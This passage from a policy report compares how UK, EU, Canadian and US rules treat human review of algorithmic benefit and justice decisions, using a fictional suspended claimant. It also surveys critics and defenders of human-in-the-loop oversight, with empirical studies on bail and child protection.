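That judgment came after the UK left the EU and does not bind British courts, and Parliament has since rewritten the British version of Article 22. Inside Privacy quotes the ICO describing the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". Under the amended UK GDPR, the UK version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679*, an agency may make significant decisions by solely automated means if it provides the safeguards in Article 22C. It must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and challenge the outcome. *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6) Regulations 2026* brought these safeguards into force in February 2026. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, so a disability claimant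 has more protection than Holt, whose claim depended on her wages.

Unlike the European text, Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The article does not define "meaningful", but ministers can do so by regulations, with Parliament's approval, and could declare that a particular kind of review does or does not count. A government could use this power to protect its own benefits system from challenge, or to raise standards by requiring a minimum time per file.

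For now, organisations have draft guidance in the ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), which tells them to consider together whether the system makes a decision about a person, whether the decision is significant and whether a human was meaningfully involved. An organisation that misidentifies the decision may check for human involvement at the wrong stage. In one of the guidance's examples, a hospital system sorts incoming patients by urgency. A doctor will eventually see each of them, but if nobody reviews the sorting, the system has already made a significant decision about who waits. In a commentary on recruitment, Chambers similarly stresses that a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect. The ICO closed its consultation on the draft on 29 May 2026 and by August was preparing a formal code of practice, according to Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty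 to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026).

Because the British safeguards apply only when no person is meaningfully involved, an agency that would rather not provide them has an incentive to add a reviewer and call the software decision support. The ICO reports that many organisations use such labels, and infers that many systems retain some human involvement, though the labels alone don't show how much. In a government survey that the ICO cites, 84 per cent of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs and 67 per cent reported significant checking, but the organisations were describing their own conduct.

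Holt would still have some remedy if Reid's review were real. She could appeal, and Huq argues that public bodies' ordinary duty to make reasonable inquiries should include checking whether the system they rely on is reliable.

### What the AI Act requires of the overseer

The EU's AI Act covers recommendations directly. Its duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, and adding a human reviewer does not by itself remove a system from that class. Article 14, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the companies that supply these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article mentions particularly in connection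 with systems that inform or recommend.

Awareness of automation bias is a modest safeguard, because Reid could be fully aware of it and still have only seven minutes for each file. Article 14 also does not require a person to approve every output. Its one strict rule concerns remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive the second check for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could lead to someone being detained.

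The agency using the system has its own duties, which relate more closely to Reid's difficulties. Article 26 (the European Commission's *Article 26*) requires it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". The agency must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months and tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them. A lawyer for Holt could argue that an officer with sixty files and the payslips in another program lacks the necessary support. The agency's lawyer would point out that the same article leaves the agency free to organise its own resources.

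If oversight turns out to be nominal, regulators can order the supplier or the agency to make changes and can fine them, although each member state decides how far its own public bodies can be fined. Article 14 does not automatically cancel the decision that the nominal reviewer approved, so Holt would have to seek her payment another way.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Benefits systems belong in the stand-alone group, which includes AI used to control access to essential services. Legislators postponed the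 duties partly because of delays in writing the technical standards, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

Public agencies with older systems may have even longer to comply. The amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* exempts high-risk systems already in use when the rules take effect, unless their designs change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their designs stay the same. So an agency that installs a fraud classifier in 2027 and doesn't change its design could run it for about three years before Articles 14 and 26 apply.

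The Omnibus also weakened a duty that was already in force. Organisations previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that staff working with AI understood it sufficiently. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that they now only have to help staff develop that understanding, and need not guarantee any particular level. The stricter training duty in Article 26 will still apply to high-risk systems once it takes effect.

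Article 22 of the GDPR may change too. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a separate package on data and cybersecurity that would reword the article. Freshfields reports that the package is still in negotiation, with agreement expected in the first half of 2027.

### Canada and the United States

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, avoids the problem with "solely". It defines an automated decision system as technology that assists or replaces a human decision-maker's judgement, so a department cannot escape the directive by adding someone like Reid. The department answers a questionnaire that places the system on one of four levels, based on how serious and lasting its effects could be. At the lower two levels, the system may decide without direct human involvement. In the 2021 version, as Green describes it, high-risk systems require people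 to intervene during the process and a human to make the final decision.

Whether a human must decide Holt's case depends on the suspension's rating in the questionnaire. A suspension that a second officer can reverse within weeks might count as moderate and short-lived, which would put it at a level where no human has to decide. Holt, who may have rent to pay in those weeks, might consider it more serious. Where the directive does require a human to make the final decision, an official who approves recommendations with a routine click could satisfy its wording but defeat its purpose. The government enforces the directive mainly through its own internal management, so a claimant cannot simply invoke it as she could a statutory right.

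The American federal rule is memo M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on people's rights, safety or access to services. This trigger is closer to the SCHUFA test than to Article 22, because a recommendation can be a principal basis for a decision even if a person approves it. Agencies must train the people who operate such systems, provide suitable human oversight, and give the people affected access to human review and appeal where appropriate. They had a year to comply. An agency that cannot meet the minimum practices is supposed to stop using the system, although its chief AI officer can waive individual requirements. The memo does not bind the state and county offices that run much of the American welfare system.

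States have their own rules, some of them narrow. Washington's 2020 law on facial recognition requires agencies to subject high-impact decisions to "meaningful human review", which it defines as review by trained people with authority to alter the decision. The law would not help Holt, because her case did not involve facial recognition. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) names Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana among the states building broader frameworks, which include some combination of system inventories, impact assessments and human review.

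### One suspension under each rule

Holt's agency is fictional, so this report can place it in different countries while keeping the facts the same. In each country, the software scored her claim at 0.81 and recommended suspension, and Reid accepted the recommendation without opening the payslips.

| Rule | If Reid's review was meaningful | If it was nominal |
|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Does not cover the suspension, unless a court treats the score itself as the decision | Unlawful, unless legislation authorises it and gives Holt safeguards |
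| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Will apply from December 2027, or by August 2030 for an older system | Will apply on the same dates; the agency may be in breach, but the suspension stands until someone overturns it |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | Does not apply | Lawful if the agency provides the four safeguards |
| Canada's directive | Applies; the impact level determines whether a human must decide | At the higher levels, defeats the purpose of the rule |
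| US memo M-25-21 | Applies if a federal agency uses the score as a principal basis | The agency must improve its oversight, obtain a waiver or stop using the system |
| Washington's facial recognition law | Does not apply | Does not apply |

Under the European and British privacy rules, the case depends almost entirely on whether Reid's review counts as a human decision. He had authority to refuse the recommendation, though only with his team leader's agreement, and he may well have been competent to read a payslip. But he did not weigh the recommendation on Holt's file against anything else, so under the criteria the ICO summarised in 2019, Holt has a strong argument that her suspension was fully automated.

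Article 22A concerns human involvement in taking "the decision", which here means the decision about Holt, so the agency would gain little by replying that Reid opens the payslips on plenty of other files. One officer using one screen could therefore make a human decision and, ten minutes later, a solely automated one. The agency would owe four safeguards to the second claimant and none to the first, and it could tell the two cases apart only if it recorded what Reid had looked at. Offering the safeguards to everyone whom the system flags would be cheaper and safer.

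Holt would still have to find out that she had been scored. European and British law let her request the personal data the agency holds about her, which should include the 0.81 score, but she would have to think to ask. If Reid had reviewed her file carefully, only the AI Act, among the European and British rules in the table, would clearly require the agency to tell her without being asked that a system had helped make the decision. If the agency's system is an old one, that duty may not apply until August 2030.

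## The view that human review excuses bad systems

Most of the rules that might help Karen Holt depend on what Tom Reid did with her file. Critics of human review think this excuses his agency too easily. They argue that the agency should first have had to show that a classifier belonged in a benefits office at all, and that Reid's presence made it easy to skip that step. They would rely more on institutional oversight, which requires an agency to justify a system publicly and win approval before using it. Green makes this argument most fully in a survey of 41 policies.

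### Forty-one policies and two flaws

Green searched for recent laws and bills on AI and privacy, and read academic work and news stories about regulation. He also collected documents on controversial American risk tools, including those that courts use to predict whether defendants will be arrested again and the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps child welfare staff decide which families to investigate. Of the 41 documents he found that discussed human oversight, 23 were laws or bills, eight were official guidance and ten concerned the risk tools.

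He then sorted the documents by their central principle. Twenty, all of them laws or bills, restrict "solely" automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen, including all ten on the risk tools, stress that officials must keep their discretion. The other seven call for "meaningful" human input. Because Green sought out two controversial tools, these numbers don't show how common each approach is worldwide. His argument doesn't depend on how common they are, because he thinks all three fail.

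The first flaw he alleges is that people can't do what the policies require. He cites experiments in which people followed bad advice and overrode good advice. The second alleged flaw is that policymakers who assume review works will accept systems they should have rejected, and that responsibility will move from agency leaders to front-line staff.

His main example of this false security is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts rearrest, when sentencing. The court was worried about errors and bias, so it required a list of warnings with each score and relied on judges' discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green calls this circular, since the score is useful only if it can change sentences, and then the court's worries return. That is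 a little unfair to the court, because a score could affect some sentences without settling any of them, as a probation report does. But judges would have to limit the score's influence, and Green doubts that they can.

Green also describes how Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, then answered critics by calling it only a "second opinion". In Detroit, the police chief admitted that his force's facial recognition system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, yet blamed a wrongful arrest on the investigation. If an algorithm needs so much correction, Green would improve it or stop using it.

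Part of the argument would hold even if reviewers were excellent. A detective who catches every false match has no say over whether the police should scan faces, and her good work makes it harder for anyone else to object to the scanning.

### Justification, then approval

Under Green's proposal, an agency would first write a report answering two questions. One is whether the algorithm should have any part in the decision. He would ban some uses outright, possibly including facial recognition by police. For other uses, the answer depends on how much individual judgement the decision needs and how far rigorous, open testing has shown the algorithm to be trustworthy.

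| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People mainly or solely decide; the algorithm helps only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm mainly or solely decides | People mainly or solely decide; the algorithm helps only where research shows a benefit |

Green is more permissive here than people who want a human to make every serious decision. He warns that when a trustworthy algorithm can make a routine decision, too much human involvement could make the results worse. The grid also separates two uses of the classifier that scored Holt. Choosing which claimants to telephone is close to pure prediction, but stopping a claimant's money requires judgement about her circumstances, so the agency might be able to justify only the first use.

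The other question is whether staff can oversee this particular algorithm. Green wants this tested in experiments, first with members of the public, which is quick and cheap, and then with the officials who would do the work. Holt's agency could have given its officers a batch of old claims, including some from people paid every four weeks, allowed seven minutes for each claim, and counted how many wrong suspensions they caught. None of the policies Green surveyed required a test like this.

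The agency would then publish its report and seek approval. For cities, Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It requires departments to report publicly on surveillance technology they want to use, and it lets the city council refuse it. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the American notice-and-comment procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments and explains how it has responded. This is a much weaker form of approval because the agency that wants the system also makes the final decision, though courts can review it.

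### What later critics add

Green's experiments would take place before launch, when reviewers are new to the system. *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration* (Spatola, 2024) compared chatbots that gave people instructions, answers or both. In a 2026 description of his research, Spatola reported that people given direct answers came to rely on them more over time, and then missed even obvious errors. If benefits officers behave the same way, a test in their first week would make the arrangement look safer than it is.

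Wilson and colleagues object to the phrase "human in the loop". It comes from control engineering, where a sensor sends readings to a controller and the controller sends instructions back. They argue that decision systems have no such return path. Holt's case has something like one, since her suspension becomes a training example if she doesn't appeal, but that only trains the classifier to repeat its mistake. They want anyone who encounters the phrase to ask what effect the human has and what evidence there is for it.

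Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025), in *Rethinking the Loop*, apply the criticism to American public benefits, drawing on a workshop with officials, advocates, experts and recipients. They would keep a person in individual decisions but add other controls. They say staff should see the original data beside the system's output, which would have put Holt's payslips on Reid's screen. If an agency can't review cases in time, they say it should consider deciding in the claimant's favour until it can. They concede that there is little research on what good oversight looks like in practice.

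*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) focuses mainly on the person affected. "Opting" is the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's term for making a choice that changes one's life, can't be undone and leaves other lives unlived. Ji argues that AI systems can preserve the appearance of such a choice while weakening a person's ability to make it. Ji also argues that work on human oversight mostly neglects this problem because it concentrates on the official. Holt may not have known there was a score to contest, but to an outsider, a claimant who doesn't appeal seems to have accepted the decision.

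Ji's account fits decisions about careers and education better than it fits a suspended payment, which the agency can restore. It would apply to a job seeker who never hears about a training course because an algorithm placed her in a low-support category. Ji asks institutions to repair such lost alternatives, but it would be hard to establish what the job seeker would have done with the course.

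The five proposals would give an agency different duties. Wilson and colleagues mostly pose questions for researchers, so their row shows what answering those questions would involve.

| Proposal | Before launch | While the system is in use | When it fails or causes harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Justify the system, test it with its users and win public approval | Track overrides and check them for racial disparities | Hold the leaders who adopted it to account |
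| Spatola | Check that the workload leaves time for scrutiny | Test whether staff still notice failures after long exposure | Make sure that staff can use their override rights in practice |
| Wilson and colleagues | State what the human adds, with evidence | Record how often staff override and why | Examine what happened to the people affected |
| Ji | Disclose what the system can't know and which values it assumes | Keep alternatives visible and offer human support | Reopen decisions and give second chances |
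| Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban | Ask recipients and staff whether AI is suitable | Fund enough reviewers and report regularly to the public | Return to a human-only process and fix the fault for everyone |

### Can weak review be worse than none?

The answer depends partly on what the reviewer can change. If Reid can only cancel suspensions that the system proposes, even careless review can't add a wrongful one. If 94 of every 100 flagged claimants are honest, a reviewer who recognises only one honest person in ten still lets about nine of those 94 keep their money. He may let some fraud through, and the agency might do more good by spending his salary on faster appeals.

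Review is more dangerous when an official can be harsher than the system. According to Green, American judges often override recommendations to release defendants before trial. Wilson and colleagues also cite an analysis of over a hundred studies. In that analysis, adding people to an AI that outperformed them made the results worse overall.

All these comparisons assume that an agency would use the same system with or without a reviewer, which is what the critics dispute. Suppose that with no reviewer, the fraud manager would have dared to suspend payments only above a score of 0.85, which would stop the money of 40 honest claimants. Having a reviewer persuades him that 0.70 is safe, and that threshold flags 94. If $N_0$ is the first number, $N_1$ the second and $r$ the share of honest claimants whom the reviewer rescues, review reduces wrongful suspensions only if $(1-r)N_1 < N_0$, which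 means

$$r > 1 - \frac{N_0}{N_1}$$

Here the reviewer has to rescue more than 57 per cent. A reviewer who rescues 10 per cent leaves more than twice as many honest people without money as the cautious system would have on its own.

So weak review can be worse than none, but how often depends on whether managers reason like this. Green's evidence is mostly statements by agencies, vendors and courts defending their systems. It shows that they use human review as a justification, but not how many systems they would otherwise have abandoned. Some agencies might have run the same software with no reviewer.

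An appeal may not make up for weak review, because the hearing may not be independent of the system either. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban say that hearing officers often defer to the algorithm, or have no other criteria left to apply.

### Amsterdam's attempt

Amsterdam tried something close to institutional oversight with Smart Check, an algorithm for choosing which welfare applications to investigate further. It used 15 data points, and an employee checked the applications it selected, according to the Dutch government's algorithm register. By the city's account on openresearch.amsterdam, the developers presented their work in late 2021 to the Participatieraad, an advisory council of up to 15 citizens and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022, the council advised the city to stop. It considered the use of age as a risk factor discriminatory, and thought the city was processing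 too much personal data to find a small number of irregularities.

The developers removed some variables and tried Smart Check on real applications from April to August 2023. The evaluation suggested that it raised fewer false alarms than the old method, but couldn't establish whether it discriminated. An outside expert recommended ending the project, the responsible alderman ended it that November, and the city council agreed the following April. A Pulitzer Center summary of a journalistic investigation is less favorable to the algorithm, saying that the city followed emerging best practices and still found the system "not fair and effective".

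Elected politicians therefore rejected a system that came with a human reviewer, which Reid had no power to do. But they did so only after the city had tried it on real applicants, more than a year after the applicants' representatives had said no. Rejecting it may also have done harm, because if the evaluation was right about false alarms, returning to the old method meant investigating more people needlessly. An agency that follows Green's advice and leaves decisions to people until an algorithm is shown to work should measure those people's mistakes too.

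The Participatieraad could only advise, and it ceased to exist in 2024. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want benefit recipients to have formal powers, ideally to approve or reject a system and at least to obtain information from agencies and contractors. They also want recipients to be paid for this work without the money counting against their benefits. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decision Subject Representative Program for AI Systems* (2026) proposes bringing affected people into federal purchasing and technical standards. Its model is the Food and Drug Administration, which trains patients to take part in decisions such as how drug trials are designed. The proposal warns of "participation washing", in which officials consult people for show.

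### Approving a model that keeps changing

Amsterdam spent three years on one algorithm with 15 inputs. A general-purpose model, such as the ones behind chatbots, may change several times while a council considers it. If approval takes a year and the supplier releases a new version every four months, councillors will vote on a model three versions out of date. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* points out that a study of a model's bias covers only one version, and that nobody has established how often such studies should be repeated.

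New uses are an even bigger difficulty, because creating one takes only a prompt. An officer might use a chatbot for seemingly harmless office work, such as summarising an incident report, and a supervisor might then rely on the summary to decide whether a child is at risk. The paper recommends using narrow tools wherever they can do the job, and pausing operational use of general-purpose models in policing until researchers can evaluate them for specific police tasks. It also calls for an independent national body with authority over their use. But many agencies have already adopted AI. By 2024, 59 per cent of American state and local government employees said that their agency had made an AI application available, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026).

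A council could still approve a use and a test instead of a particular model. It might allow software to pick claims for review, set a maximum error rate and require every new version to meet it on a changing set of old claims with known outcomes. The policing paper's argument probably counts against this approach, since it treats any system built on a general-purpose model as general-purpose, however narrow its task. That objection seems too strong for picking claims, because an agency can count wrong flags the same way whatever system produced them. It is much more convincing for written analysis, because a summary of Holt's file could state every fact correctly but omit how often she is paid, and no simple error rate would capture that.

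### Using both kinds of oversight

Defenders of human review reply that an agency can have both human review and institutional oversight, and Green himself doesn't want governments to remove human review altogether. Darapaneni and colleagues would have senior people approve a system, staff monitor it, and a person decide individual cases when a lot of money is involved or the claimant is vulnerable. They add that nobody can approve every action of an AI agent that plans and carries out a long task, so some systems will have to depend on monitoring and good records of what the agent did.

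Each kind of oversight can also supply what the other lacks. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban imagine a system that regularly underestimates how much home care people with cerebral palsy need. They would have senior staff change the system rather than expect front-line staff to correct it one person at a time. But senior staff may learn of the fault only because somebody below them keeps overriding the system's estimates. If Reid had opened Holt's payslips, he could have restored one payment. If ten officers had done the same that October and someone had counted their overrides, the agency could have changed the income window for everyone paid every four weeks. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) similarly criticises governments for introducing impact assessments, public registers and audits separately and seldom connecting them.

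Combining council approval with officer review can still produce false security. A council may approve a doubtful classifier because officers will check its flags, and the officers may check less carefully because the council has approved it. The council could guard against this by requiring the agency to regularly mix old claims with known errors into officers' ordinary work. If officers caught too few, the agency would have to stop suspending payments on the classifier's advice until they did better.

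## The view that AI advice improves government

Defenders of AI advice think critics too rarely compare it with the work of officials who don't use it. An agency could make this comparison by giving old claims with known errors to officers with and without the software. In *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, the legal scholars Coglianese and Lai (2022) argue that government already runs on algorithms, in officials' heads and in legislative and administrative procedure, and that these often fail and are hard to inspect. They would judge a digital system by whether it does a particular job better than the people now doing it.

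### Officials on their own

In *A Framework for Governmental Use of Machine Learning*, a report for a US federal body, Coglianese lists memory, fatigue and ageing among the physical limits on human decisions. Coglianese and Lai add racial prejudice and groupthink. A claimant can't tell whether the officer deciding her claim is tired, and the file won't record it.

Courts have similar problems. *Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law* draws on half a million American asylum decisions by 441 judges. One way it detects judges who give little weight to the facts is by trying to predict their rulings before they hear the cases. If the predictions are accurate, the hearings probably changed little. The test isn't conclusive, because some claims are so strong that any judge would grant them.

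Delay does harm too. British asylum appeals took nearly 50 weeks on average in April 2025, according to EIN, an immigration law information service. People who get a decision may not learn the reasons for it. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, describes form letters that cite obscure criteria and leave claimants unsure what evidence they lacked. Even when an official does give reasons, he notes, nobody can verify that they are the real ones, because people often can't accurately report what influenced their judgement.

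### The bail study

The best-known attempt to compare officials with a machine concerns bail, where American judges decide whether defendants await trial at home or in jail. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied 758,027 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. State law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court, so the researchers trained a model to predict this risk from the charge, the defendant's criminal record and age. Judges released nearly half of the 1 per cent of defendants with the highest predicted risk, and more than half of those released failed to appear.

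Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. A judge may have jailed a man because he seemed agitated in court, which the data don't include. A model that treats him like calmer men with the same record will underestimate his risk.

The researchers got around part of this problem by comparing strict and lenient judges, who see similar defendants because cases reach them more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 defendants out of 100, and 15 fail to return. A strict judge releases 80 out of a similar 100, and 12 fail to return. By jailing ten more people, the strict judge has prevented three failures. Suppose the model then picks ten of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. The researchers know what all 90 did, so they can count how many failures this would have prevented. If the answer is six, the model has chosen better than the strict judge.

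The model outperformed the judges in the main simulation, where failures to appear fell by up to 24.7 per cent with no change in the jailing rate, or jailing fell by up to 41.9 per cent with no increase in failures to appear. These gains were compatible with smaller racial disparities. But the simulation re-ranked every defendant, so it had to use the behaviour of similar defendants whom judges had released to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released. Comparing lenient and strict judges can't check that estimate for defendants whom even the most lenient judge would jail.

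Judges might also have had goals other than making sure defendants appear in court. A judge may jail a man who is likely to appear for fear that he will attack someone. Kleinberg and colleagues tested this possibility and found that their simulated gains extended to violent crime. But no dataset would let them test every legitimate concern, such as a judge's reluctance to separate a mother from her children.

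No judge used the model in this study, but Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who receive an algorithm's advice and can override it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, they report that 90 per cent of these judges do worse than the algorithm when they override it, and that most choose their overrides no better than chance. This is good evidence for using algorithms in bail decisions, but it doesn't show that every product on sale works well. According to *Psychological AI*, COMPAS, the commercial tool in the Loomis case, predicts no more accurately than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. American courts have consulted it for more than a million defendants.

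### Results from working offices

More recent evidence comes from officials using AI advice in their daily work. American child protection agencies receive about four million reports a year and can't visit every family. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) examines a county where teams of about five social workers meet on weekday mornings and take minutes to decide whether to investigate each report. They investigate about 30 per cent.

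Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial with 4,681 referrals. For some families, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the agency would place a child in foster care within two years. For the others, the teams worked as before. Workers could ignore the score, but they consulted it in at least 73 per cent of the decisions where they had it. Children in the group with scores had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall. This design avoids the main weakness of the bail study, because hospitals record injuries whether or not anyone has investigated the family.

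The trial also gives some evidence on bias. Without the tool, teams investigated Black children at much higher rates than other children, even after the researchers adjusted for risk. With the tool, they investigated fewer Black children with low risk scores, and Grimon and Mills could not detect an offsetting increase in harm. Only 4 per cent of the children in the sample were Black, so this finding is tentative.

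The score is flawed because it predicts what the agency will do. A tool could forecast foster placements perfectly and still be a poor guide to which families need a visit. Suppose one child has a 40 per cent chance of serious harm, which an investigation would cut to 38, and another has a 20 per cent chance, which an investigation would cut to 8. An investigator who ranked the children by risk would visit the first, but visiting the second would reduce the chance of harm by 12 percentage points instead of 2.

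The social workers seem to have corrected for this. Their notes suggest that the score prompted them to discuss what had recently changed in a family, and they didn't simply investigate more of the high-scoring children. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone, although legal and practical constraints prevented them from testing the tool alone. So the trial supports advising people more than replacing them. It may not apply to Tom Reid, who suspended Karen Holt's benefit. The social workers had information that the tool lacked and discussed it with colleagues, whereas Reid worked alone, with the payslips in another program.

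Other public bodies have measured speed. The UK's Home Office piloted two AI tools for asylum officials in 2024. Norris, the responsible minister, reported in a parliamentary answer (*Asylum*, 2026) that officials with AI summaries reviewed interview transcripts 23 minutes faster than a comparison group, a saving of 32 per cent. A search tool for information about applicants' home countries saved 37 minutes a case. Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* records that the first figure is based on 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it, and that technical specialists reviewed every summary for accuracy. The saving doesn't account for the specialists' time, and the department would have to pay for those checks or do without them if it used the tool nationally.

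Faster decisions are also not necessarily accurate. Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire* reports that 23 per cent of the caseworkers who tested the summaries were not fully confident in them. If faster decisions contain more mistakes, more applicants will join the 50-week queue for appeals, and the department may lose the time it saved.

Large measured gains are still uncommon. The OECD's *How artificial intelligence is accelerating the digital government journey* reports that 70 per cent of the countries in its 2023 index had used AI in internal processes and 33 per cent had used it to design or implement policy, but that the impact was not yet transformative. The OECD nevertheless counts inaction among the risks governments should manage.

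### When everyone gets the same mistake

Consistency is one of the main attractions of AI advice, since two claimants with identical files should get identical answers. But an appeal is less likely to correct a mistake if the appeal officer follows the same system that made it. Suppose a group of officials wrongly suspend payments to 100 of 1,000 honest claimants. If all 100 appeal to a second official who makes unrelated mistakes at the same rate, 10 lose their appeals. A more accurate AI system wrongly suspends payments to only 60, but if all 60 appeal to an officer who follows the same system, they all lose.

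Critics object that a uniform system repeats its mistakes, and supporters usually reply that an agency can correct the system once for everybody. Caputo observes that a successful appeal against one biased official does little to improve the work of thousands of others, but a ruling that forces an agency to fix its software affects every later case. Consistency makes a mistake worse until somebody finds it and easier to fix afterwards, so a uniform system needs an appeal route that doesn't depend on the system itself.

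### What American law allows

In *Regulating by Robot*, Coglianese and Lehr (2017) argue that American constitutional and administrative law already allows much governing by algorithm, including some decisions that no official reviews individually.

One potential obstacle is the nondelegation doctrine, which limits how Congress can hand over its lawmaking power. Congress must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide whoever receives the power, and courts have accepted principles as vague as the public interest. A machine-learning system needs a precise numerical goal to work, so Coglianese and Lehr think its use would easily meet this requirement. They compare relying on an algorithm with relying on a thermometer to decide how cold to store fish.

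The comparison with a thermometer works for the calculation but not for everything around it, because setting the 0.70 threshold applied to Holt required a value judgement that reading a thermometer does not. Coglianese and Lehr would reply that officials still choose the goal. In *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, Coglianese (2021) goes further and suggests that algorithms might serve democratic institutions more faithfully than people do. That depends on elected representatives knowing what goal the officials chose.

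The other main obstacle is due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure. Courts weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of error and the value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest, including cost. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court allowed officials to end disability benefits without a prior hearing, partly because appeals had reversed only 3.3 per cent of decisions. Another court accepted an error rate of 4.4 per cent, while others rejected rates of around 50 per cent. Coglianese and Lehr infer that courts would probably accept an automated system with an error rate below 5 per cent.

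Coglianese and Lehr recognise, however, that reversals miss people who never appeal. If an agency wrongly suspends 200 of 1,000 claimants and only 33 of them appeal, the error rate is 20 per cent but the reversal rate is at most 3.3 per cent. Claimants who do appeal may struggle to challenge a statistical model, so Coglianese and Lehr suggest independent experts or an expert review before the agency adopts the system. They also concede that an older case, *Goldberg v. Kelly*, might still rule out machine learning in state welfare decisions, which are the closest American equivalent to Holt's.

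Coglianese and Lehr argued that a statute giving power to "the Secretary" lets her rely on an algorithm. They drew some support from *Chevron*, which required judges to accept agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024. Their constitutional argument doesn't depend on it, but an agency can now expect a harder time defending its reading of a statute.

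### Making the state easier to inspect

Coglianese and Lehr mostly ask whether existing law can accommodate AI, while Caputo thinks AI could repair a fault in that law. Since Congress created a commission to regulate the railways in 1887, American government has relied on expert agencies whose work is hard for judges, legislators and citizens to understand. Courts can't easily check the science, so they have responded by checking procedure. The procedures have accumulated until they too are hard to follow. Changing one number in an air-quality standard recently took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page preamble.

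Caputo argues that the Supreme Court has tried to make government comprehensible by moving power from agencies to courts, Congress and the president. He agrees that government has become too hard to understand, but thinks the Court's remedy makes it less capable. He proposes instead a "fourth settlement," following three earlier bargains between expertise and oversight, that would make complicated government easier to understand. A legislator's assistant could ask an AI system which assumptions drive a cost estimate and how the estimate changes without them. A citizen could get help turning a complaint into an objection that the agency must answer. Holt's letter could have stated that her October income appeared to have doubled and that payslips showing four-weekly pay would settle the matter, provided that this was the real reason for the suspension.

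Caputo expects AI to help most with routine decisions such as benefit claims, where officials apply fairly definite criteria to many cases. In technical rulemaking, he thinks AI can make the evidence easier to examine but can't remove scientific uncertainty. For choices between values, such as privacy and security, he wants AI to set out the options and democratic institutions to choose. Otherwise officials could pass off a political choice as a technical result ("values laundering").

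He proposes three legal changes. Each agency would keep a Model and System Dossier, a record of each system's purpose, data, tests, changes and responsible officials. The dossier would also show whether reviewers use their discretion in practice. If an update substantially changed the outcomes, the reasoning or the effects on particular groups, the agency would have to give notice and explain the change. Courts would presume that the technical parts of a decision were reasonable if the agency had passed a proper audit, though a claimant could still win by proving a specific flaw. Audit units inside agencies would share the auditing with outside bodies such as GAO, and a central office would examine the systems with the greatest impact.

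Other safeguards apply to people like Reid. Auditors would check reviewers at random for approvals made too quickly for anyone to have read the file. They would also monitor override rates and investigate officials who never override the system or seem to do so randomly. To interpret those rates, they would need some cases with known answers, as the five-member panel showed. For the most serious decisions, Caputo would require officials to give their own reasons instead of just accepting or rejecting the advice. That would remove Reid's incentive to accept a recommendation to avoid the paperwork.

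Caputo acknowledges that all this could become another layer of procedure. He says his proposal fails unless the cost of oversight grows more slowly than the complexity of what it oversees. A $2 million audit costs $200 a decision if the system makes 10,000 decisions, but $2 if it makes a million. If the supplier changes the model often and each version needs a new audit, much of that saving disappears. Auditors would also have a large workload, since federal agencies had reported 3,611 uses of AI by spring 2026, 445 of them high-impact.

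### Dependence on suppliers

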